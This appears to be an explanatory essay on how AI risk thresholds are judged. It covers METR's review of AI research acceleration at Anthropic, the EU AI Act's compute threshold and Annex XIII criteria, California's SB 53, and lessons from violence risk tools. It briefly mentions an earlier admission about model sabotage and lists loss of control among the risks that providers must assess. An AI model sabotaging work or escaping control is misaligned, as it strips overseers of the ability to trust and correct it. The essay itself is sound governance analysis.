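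On METR's central estimates, Anthropic was close to doubling its historical rate of progress but well short of doubling the rate expected without AI, and the policy requires both. If progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 1.9, with AI accounting for 80% of the extra 0.9, it would now run at 1.18 without AI. The current pace is therefore 1.9 times the historical rate but only 1.6 times (1.9 ÷ 1.18) the rate expected without AI. To be double that rate, with AI's share still at 80%, the current pace would have to be about 2.7 times the historical rate, which is near the top of METR's confidence interval.

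nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread open since 2024, questions whether AI is the cause at all. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough at the time to explain that. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, so it could be the same advance in training, arriving later.

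METR's case for AI's role relies partly on how long the faster pace has lasted. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but in METR's view they can't explain why it has continued. nostalgebraist's comparison weakens this argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from AI. The comparison would matter more for the baselines than for the automation condition, which requires only plausibility. If a new training method alone can double the pace, Anthropic should expect faster progress without AI than its own past suggests, and 1.9 times the old rate might be no faster than that expected progress.

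### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity.

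According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A programmer who writes a tool in one hour instead of twelve may still wait three days for chips to test it on. The polls might still show a trend, since the same people presumably make similar mistakes each time, but even if their answers really doubled, that wouldn't show how much faster the models are improving.

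METR had already concluded, in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Taken at face value, the October staff polls would have implied a far greater acceleration than any of the other data. People's impressions of their own speed seem to be a poor basis for deciding whether the threshold has been met.

### What METR saw and could not publish

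METR had much better access than outside evaluators usually get. It saw scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for future models. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other AI developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued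 that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks METR is worried about. His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same details secret.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Although METR had seen more of the evidence than any other outsider and had often discussed it with two of the Anthropic staff who knew it best, it still had no rule for weighing interviews, benchmark trends and data on algorithmic efficiency against one another. Its conclusion of "around twice" is a holistic judgement, which METR described as subjective.

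Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff didn't fully agree with one another either. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her colleagues had leaned against that conclusion for the July models. Part of the difference may be timing, since she had data up to October. But concluding "crossed" from "around twice, possibly 1.3" also requires a judgement, which she was more willing to make.

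### The filing and the system card

Anthropic revised the relevant paragraph of its prospectus twice in just over two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in the version quoted by Zinner, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

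Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic writes that it doesn't think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also reports that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers, which rules out the first route for now.

The two statements look contradictory, but both can be true. The card is about one existing model. The filing is about the pace at which models improve, which no single model can show, and the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. If progress so far is 1.9 times the baseline and Anthropic forecasts 2.3 for its next models, then no current model demonstrates a doubling and Anthropic still meets the threshold. (Those numbers are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published its own.)

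Letting expectations count makes sense because a benchmark score reflects research finished months earlier. A company that waits for the trend line to reach 2 will find out late. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its Critical threshold for self-improvement.

But the policy gives no time limit for the expectation, so expecting AI progress to double in ten years would count as much as expecting it to double next quarter. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or when it will come. The redactions also prevented METR from describing forecasts for future models. METR could at least recalculate the August verdict from the private report, but the published evidence doesn't allow anyone outside Anthropic to do the same for the November verdict.

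In August, the policy already allowed Anthropic to count expected progress. Anthropic may have changed its verdict because of the new models, METR's findings, a new forecast or a different reading of "expect". Any of these would be a legitimate reason, but they would have different implications for the next decision. If new scores caused the change, outsiders could look for a similar rise elsewhere. A different reading of "expect" would have changed the threshold without changing its text.

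### What follows from meeting it

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
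- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party

The list does not include a pause. The more demanding measures, such as a strong argument that not even the chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them on its own. In the filing it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

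Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, predicted that Anthropic would assess its models more honestly once an unwelcome finding no longer forced it to pause or slow down. The November determination is better evidence for this than the earlier admission about sabotage, because Anthropic declared the threshold met while the published estimates were still mostly below 2. However, the listing gave Anthropic other motives. Companies that sell shares can be liable to investors if they leave out a material risk, so securities law may have influenced the determination as much as the safety policy did. Many investors would also welcome news of faster progress.

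It isn't clear whether the determination makes outside review compulsory. That depends partly on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic judges by this same threshold. If no current model meets the threshold, a strict reader could conclude that there is nothing to review yet, even though the company as a whole has met it.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. Outside tests are unlikely to replace that analysis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November, that the research abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If Anthropic published a forecast with a date, an expected slope and a baseline, anyone could compare it with the scores of the next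 few models. Without those details, even a later slowdown wouldn't show that the determination was wrong.

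## Lists of criteria in law: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and decided for itself when it had met it, whereas in the European Union lawmakers set the threshold and gave the decision to a public authority, the European Commission. The EU's AI Act puts duties on every company that offers a "general-purpose" AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

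### The line at 10^25

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also carries systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because no test measures high-impact capabilities directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A common way to approximate this number is to count six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

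The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply this rule. A provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. Any further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's training, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by renaming a later version.

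The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but applies it more loosely. A chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 operations stays outside the rules because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

The higher threshold is easy to apply but has quickly become dated. In December 2024, a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). By April 2026, tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member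 states object. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the figure in the Act's text was still 10^25 in late July.

### Arguing a model out of the class

Article 52 of the AI Act allows a provider to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk even though it has met the threshold for presuming such risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission assesses whether the arguments are strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

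The Commission has no formula for deciding whether a model above the compute threshold can be taken out of the systemic-risk category. It expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its size, its training techniques and the tools it will use. It then considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with any other element that affects what the model can do. So providers have to notify the Commission under a fixed rule, but the Commission decides which of their models can leave the category by holistic judgement over an open, unweighted list.

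Safeguards don't help a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risks. In the Commission's view, a well-protected model still poses such risks, and the provider must keep managing them. A low rate of answered queries, which was enough under xAI's old policy, would therefore not work as a rebuttal.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" also shifts over time, because the Commission says the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations was close to the state of the art in 2023 and would be far behind it now, so its provider has a much stronger case today that it is not among the most advanced. But the guidelines don't specify how far behind a model must be. If a model scores 85% of what the leaders score on most benchmarks, officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is among the most advanced.

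A provider's duties apply from the moment its model crosses the threshold, and continue while the Commission considers any arguments against the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* gives the size of the panel as 60 independent experts. For a designation, the Commission has to use the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. In shortened form, they are:

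- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach
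- (g) the number of registered end-users

This list is best read as exhaustive. It opens with "the following criteria", without "such as" or "in particular", and under Article 52 the Commission designates models "on the basis of" those criteria. Article 52 also gives the Commission power to specify and update the criteria by delegated act, which it would hardly need if it could add criteria at will. A designation that depended on an eighth criterion would be vulnerable in court, although a duty to take seven into account arguably doesn't forbid considering another. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

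The individual criteria are much more open than the list. Criterion (e) names no benchmark, so it covers almost any test of what a model can do. The Commission could use an outside tester's unexpected finding under (e), whereas a company bound to a fixed test score could not. The list leaves out some facts that seem relevant, such as the provider's record of past incidents and whether anyone can download the model's weights.

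The annex does not rank or weight the criteria. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment", which means holistic judgement. Only criterion (f) has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but this presumption does not decide whether the model is designated. Weights are unlikely to be added soon, because the February 2026 list of priorities that LexisNexis describes put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

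### Little compute and very many users

Suppose a company releases a cheap model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and it becomes a standard component of office software. By the same approximation, its training took 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations, 36% of the limit.

| Criterion | The invented model | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| (a) parameters | 30 billion | unclear, since there is no reference value |
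| (b) data | 20 trillion tokens | unclear, for the same reason |
| (c) compute | 3.6 × 10^24 | against |
| (d) inputs and outputs | text and images in, text out | neither |
| (e) evaluations | well below the leading models | against |
| (f) market reach | 25,000 business users | for, by presumption |
| (g) end-users | 40 million | for, though there is no cut-off |

The company has no duty to notify anyone, because compute is currently the only trigger for that duty. The Commission would have to find the model on its own or hear about it from the panel.

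The Commission could then decide either way. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and the recital also treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the model's 25,000 business users could be enough. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. The Commission relies on that definition in its guidelines when it explains how providers can rebut the presumption. If systemic risk requires such capabilities, a model with weak test results can't qualify, however many users it has.

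The definition seems to mean that reach should strengthen a case based on capability rather than replace it, but the wording of Article 51 is hard to reconcile with that. The guidelines do not settle the question. The Commission's research service published an external study of it, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues.

If the Commission designated the model, the heavier duties would begin when the Commission told the company. After six months the company could ask for a reassessment, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. A fall to 9,000 business users would qualify, but a complaint that the Commission had given too much weight to reach would have to go to court, because it would involve nothing new. The company would struggle to show that the Commission had made an error,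 because the criteria have no stated weights.

### Tiers that each provider defines

Once a model is in the class, the Act requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts supplied much of the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter builds on the companies' own frameworks. Signing the Code is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. A provider that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

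| List in the chapter | Open or exhaustive | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | a minimum, which the provider has to extend if it finds others | which further risks its model poses |
| Evaluation methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and trials with human volunteers | open | which methods suit the risk |
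| Safety measures, such as filtering training data or monitoring use | open, given as examples | which measures to adopt |
| Security measures | a set list, with substitutes allowed if they meet the same objective | whether a substitute is good enough |
| Conditions for risk tiers | fixed | the tiers themselves |

A risk tier is much the same as a capability threshold. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, though it may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the provider can use different acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit them. It must explain how it will use the tiers and other criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.

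The Code's requirement for an unreached tier is useful because it means a company must extend its scale once its model reaches the top. OpenAI's published framework has nothing above Critical, so to meet the Code, OpenAI would need to add a cybersecurity tier that GPT-6 Astra hasn't reached.

Providers must also apply a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, safeguards that fail, and improvements after the assessment. The Code lets providers choose the size of the margin. With a margin of only 2%, METR's figure of 1.97 would have required Anthropic to treat its research threshold as met in August 2026.

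### Who judges the tiers

The provider makes the first judgement on its own tiers. The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The study was needed because the Code's wording on this point was unclear, and it ends with a detailed checklist.

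The provider sends its framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But the Code contains no cut-off for judging whether a tier is too high, so the Office would have to argue that the tier is inappropriate or poorly justified, against a company that knows the model far better.

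Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls this the system's main weakness. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, much as METR staff worked inside Anthropic. Lena agrees that access is necessary. But she points out that deciding what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing are choices as well as technical findings, and that providers don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without prescribing them. The taxonomy would have helped readers of Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey see how the company had counted unclear answers, but it would do less about a provider that openly chooses a lenient standard.

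The Office has begun to narrow some of this discretion. On 17 July 2026, it met companies that had signed the Code to discuss "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept more risk because of what rivals have released. OpenAI's framework has such a clause. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office's position is that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The Office also said that data on how people actually use a model can inform the assessment of its risks.

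### Enforcement so far

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million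 or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The requests are a preliminary step and don't imply that anyone broke the law.

As of November 2026, no designation under Annex XIII and no decision on a rebuttal appears to be public, so nobody outside the Commission can tell how much any of the seven criteria counts in practice. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and that list would at least show any designated model below the compute threshold.

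### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from principles, which it calls standards, by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this once for a rule, before anyone acts, while an authority does it for a standard afterwards, in each case. Until then, people have to guess what the standard requires or pay for advice. A rule is therefore worth the effort of writing when the same question comes up often, while a standard makes more sense when cases are rare and differ widely.

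The Act's design fits this well. The compute threshold handles routine cases, and developers can work out before training starts whether a model will meet it. Annex XIII covers unusual models, whose developers may not know until customers have signed up whether the model will be classed as posing systemic risk.

But Kaplow's argument also shows the drawbacks of an outdated rule. Suppose 60 models are above the threshold and 40 of them are clearly behind the leaders. A single delegated act that raised the threshold could release most of the 40. Without it, each of their providers must either accept duties meant for more dangerous models or submit a rebuttal, and the Commission must write a reasoned decision on every rebuttal. The rule then saves little work. Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because the Commission would have to designate any capable models that fell below it.

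Kaplow added that a standard gradually turns into a rule as decisions accumulate and people learn from them. The Commission must give a provider its reasons for accepting or rejecting a rebuttal, but other providers can learn from those reasons only if they can read them.

### When principles are more certain

John Braithwaite, a criminologist who studies regulation, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules give more certainty than principles when the regulated activity is simple and stable and no huge economic interests are at stake. When the activity is complex and fast-changing and the economic interests are huge, he expected principles to give more certainty, because well-advised companies can find gaps between detailed rules and each attempt to close a gap makes the rules harder to apply consistently.

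His evidence included inspections of nursing homes. American inspectors worked with hundreds of specific requirements, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, such as whether residents had a homelike environment. The Australians' ratings were more consistent. With so many requirements, American inspectors couldn't check everything, and different inspectors concentrated on different items. The Australians discussed each standard as a team until they reached a shared view.

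This suggests that open criteria don't always produce disagreement. However, the Australian inspectors applied the same standards many times and discussed them with one another. AI companies each define their own tiers, and the Commission hasn't yet applied Annex XIII often enough, if at all, to develop a shared view of it.

Braithwaite preferred binding principles backed by non-binding rules, along with regular discussion between regulators and companies. The EU has built almost exactly that. The Act contains the binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the voluntary Code supplies more specific measures, and the AI Office meets the signatories to discuss what those measures mean. The meetings of July 2026 were between the Office and the companies, which is a weaker arrangement than Braithwaite would want. He and Ian Ayres had argued in 1992 that public-interest groups should also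 take part, because regulators and companies who talk mainly to each other may become too comfortable.

The compute threshold is an awkward case for his theory. Frontier AI is complex, changing and extremely lucrative, yet nearly everyone who applies this rule reaches the same answer, because the answer depends only on the amount of compute used in training. The rule makes it clear which companies must notify the Commission, but it is much less informative about which models are dangerous.

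### Starting with principles and adding rules

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues applied this debate to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommended that lawmakers start with broad principles, have regulators closely supervise how companies follow them, urgently build regulators' expertise, and probably move towards specific rules over time. They assumed that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also expected the right level of detail to differ between requirements.

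The EU has followed the first part of this advice, using a rule to decide who has duties and principles to describe most of the duties. It has also made some of the later movement towards rules, through the checklist for assigning responsibilities and the stricter reading of marginal-risk clauses. It has fallen short on supervision. Companies had a year to interpret the principles before the Commission could enforce anything, and a unit of 36 people is small for examining the frameworks of companies that each spend billions on AI.

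The assumption that developers know best makes close supervision especially important. Developers do know the most about their models, but they would also bear the burden of a stricter tier. Without a regulator that can challenge their choices, a principle such as "define appropriate tiers" leaves providers nearly as free as they were before the law.

### California's published thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU Act, it has no procedure for a developer to show that its model is harmless, or for the state to add a model below the threshold. A model trained with less compute would therefore be outside the law even if it had 40 million users, however much damage it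 could do.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, as the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Each developer chooses its own indicators, cut-offs and aggregation rule. Unlike the EU's Code, the law doesn't require thresholds to be measurable, or require the framework to include a threshold that the model hasn't reached.

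Publishing a framework makes its thresholds easier for outsiders to examine than under the EU system, where the full framework goes to the AI Office. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic's revision of its research threshold between April and July 2026 would probably count as a material change.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to a company's promises, but it also rewards vague ones. A violation is easy to prove if a developer publishes a limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted queries and releases a model that answers 1 in 10, but it would be very difficult to prove if the developer promises to release only models whose risk it considers acceptable after weighing all the evidence.

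## How people use unweighted lists: violence risk assessment and trademark courts

Nobody can yet measure how EU officials weigh the seven criteria of Annex XIII. But mental health professionals and American judges have used similar lists for decades, and researchers have studied the results. They could compare violence risk ratings with what patients later did, and see which factors matched the verdicts in trademark cases.

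### Twenty risk factors and no total

Mental health professionals often have to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent. They used to rely on unaided opinion. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains that researchers then developed actuarial tools, which work much like an insurer's tables. The developers pick items that correlated with violence in past data and give each a fixed weight. The assessor scores the items, and the total determines the risk level. The coding rules are so specific that assessors have little room for their own opinion, according to *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, a plan for a review of such tools.

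Critics objected that actuarial tools covered few factors and ignored facts peculiar to a case, as *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* recounts. The next approach, structured professional judgement, kept the list but dropped the sum. Its leading tool is the HCR-20, short for Historical Clinical Risk Management-20, which Minoudis and colleagues (2025) describe as a set of guidelines. Its authors published versions in 1995, 1997 and 2013. The current one has twenty items:

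- ten historical factors, such as past violence, employment problems, substance use and major mental disorder
- five clinical factors, which concern the person's current or recent condition
- five risk management factors, which concern the situation the person will be in

The assessor marks each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or present, and omits it if there is no reliable information. The *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* by Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013) also has a column for rating each factor's relevance to the person as low, moderate or high. For example, a history of drug use may matter a lot for someone who has been violent only when intoxicated, and very little for someone else.

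The assessor can also consider facts outside the list, such as the setting and available resources, according to *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*. The assessor finishes by writing an explanation of what drives the risk, planning how to manage it and giving an overall rating, which in the HCR-20 is low, moderate or high, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. Critics complain that the assessor combines the evidence informally.

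The twenty items are a required minimum, and they are unweighted. The tool has no cut-off, though people generally take more factors to mean more risk, as *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version* notes. A patient with six factors who had recently threatened a particular person, for instance, could still get a higher rating than one with twelve.

Some users have added their own cut-off. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* reports that the prison service in Victoria, Australia, has clinicians score the ten historical items from a woman's file, giving each up to two points. A woman who scores 8 or more out of 20 gets the full assessment. The cut-off works like an alert threshold in an AI framework.

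### How accurate the ratings are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. For the Spanish version of the HCR-20, *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites AUCs of 0.69 to 0.77 for violent offences among people with chronic psychiatric conditions.

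Those figures are typical of the field. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* describes a "glass ceiling", with even the best tools reaching only the range statisticians commonly call acceptable, 0.70 to 0.79. According to *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, clinicians should expect about three in ten predictions to be wrong even with the best tools.

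Actuarial tools and structured judgement predict violence about equally well, but many of the studies behind this conclusion didn't test judgement. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* reports that unstructured opinion does worse than actuarial tools, while structured tools do about as well as actuarial ones when researchers score them mechanically. For example, Dolan and Blattner (2010), in *The utility of the Historical Clinical Risk -20 Scale*, rated 72 patients who had moved from high to medium security in the UK, followed them for an average of six years and tested how well the total score predicted whether the move succeeded. The total score adds up the items with equal weights, which is not how clinicians are supposed to reach their rating.

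A few studies found that the clinician's final rating was more accurate than the sum, but too few to settle the question. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the twenty items are informative, but much weaker evidence on whether judgement adds anything to them. Researchers have tested Version 2 more than 200 times, yet *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) still reported uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence for such tools in secure hospitals.

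Raters agree surprisingly well. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all differences in ratings come from the cases rather than the raters. In a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Introduction to the Special Issue of the HCR-20 Version 3*, it was 0.86 for the final rating. For single items it averaged 0.65 on the historical scale, 0.66 on the clinical scale and 0.73 on the risk management scale.

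So the raters agreed most on the step that has no formula. One likely reason is that their disagreements on single items partly cancelled out. The researchers had also chosen cases across a range of risk levels, which are easier to agree on than a series of borderline patients. Still, the result is evidence that an unweighted list need not produce inconsistent verdicts. Like the Australian nursing home inspectors in Braithwaite's study, these raters applied the same definitions to case after case.

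Trained raters can agree on a rating and all be wrong. Even when they agree, "high" has no definite meaning, because no probability is attached to it. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* describes recent attempts to tie HCR-20 ratings to defined levels of risk.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared judgement with formulas in many other fields. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways of combining the same data. In the clinical method, a person thinks the data over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the answer. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical method.

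The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) found that formulas tended to predict more accurately than people, whatever the task, the type of judge or the judge's experience. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they also had information from interviews. This is a warning about open lists, because people who add a vivid piece of evidence may feel better informed but predict less accurately. The advantage of formulas isn't large, though. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate overall.

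The formulas don't need carefully chosen weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judges with two kinds of weighted sum. One used the weights that best fitted some of the cases and was tested on others. The other put all the items on a common scale and weighted them equally. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

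| What people had to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

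Equal weights did better than the average judge every time, and better than fitted weights in three of the four comparisons. The 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee rests on only 23 students, so it is the least reliable figure. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who judged the psychiatric patients, only 5 individually did better than equal weights.

### Why crude weights work

Dawes thinks that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their codings did predict survival.

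People are also inconsistent. If a researcher works out what weights a person seems to use and applies them mechanically, the formula usually predicts better than the person does. Dawes and a colleague found that random weights did about as well, as long as each item still counted in the right direction. The person's particular weights had therefore added little beyond knowing whether each item should raise or lower the prediction, although psychologists had at first thought that the formula captured the person's expertise without the day-to-day variation.

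The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same items tend to rank cases similarly. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated items twice and another counts the second twice, their totals correlate at 0.80. The correlation is higher if the items are positively related, as test scores often are. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per item to outperform equal weights on new cases. For the twenty items of the HCR-20, that would mean 300 to 400 people with known outcomes.

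Dawes measured how well formulas rank many cases. Two formulas can produce nearly the same ranking and still disagree about a case close to the cut-off, so his finding is consistent with the earlier example of the invented developer, whose verdict changed from "crossed" to "not crossed" when the weights changed. A university that admits its top 50 applicants would lose little by using the slightly worse formula, but an AI developer has one model to decide about, and that model may be close to the cut-off.

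### Where the findings stop

All these comparisons need many similar cases with known outcomes. To fit weights to five indicators, at 15 to 20 cases per indicator, an AI developer would need 75 to 100 models, including some that had caused a catastrophe. Without such a record, nobody can show that a formula would have done better or worse than Anthropic's staff, who combined several kinds of evidence to reach their November determination.

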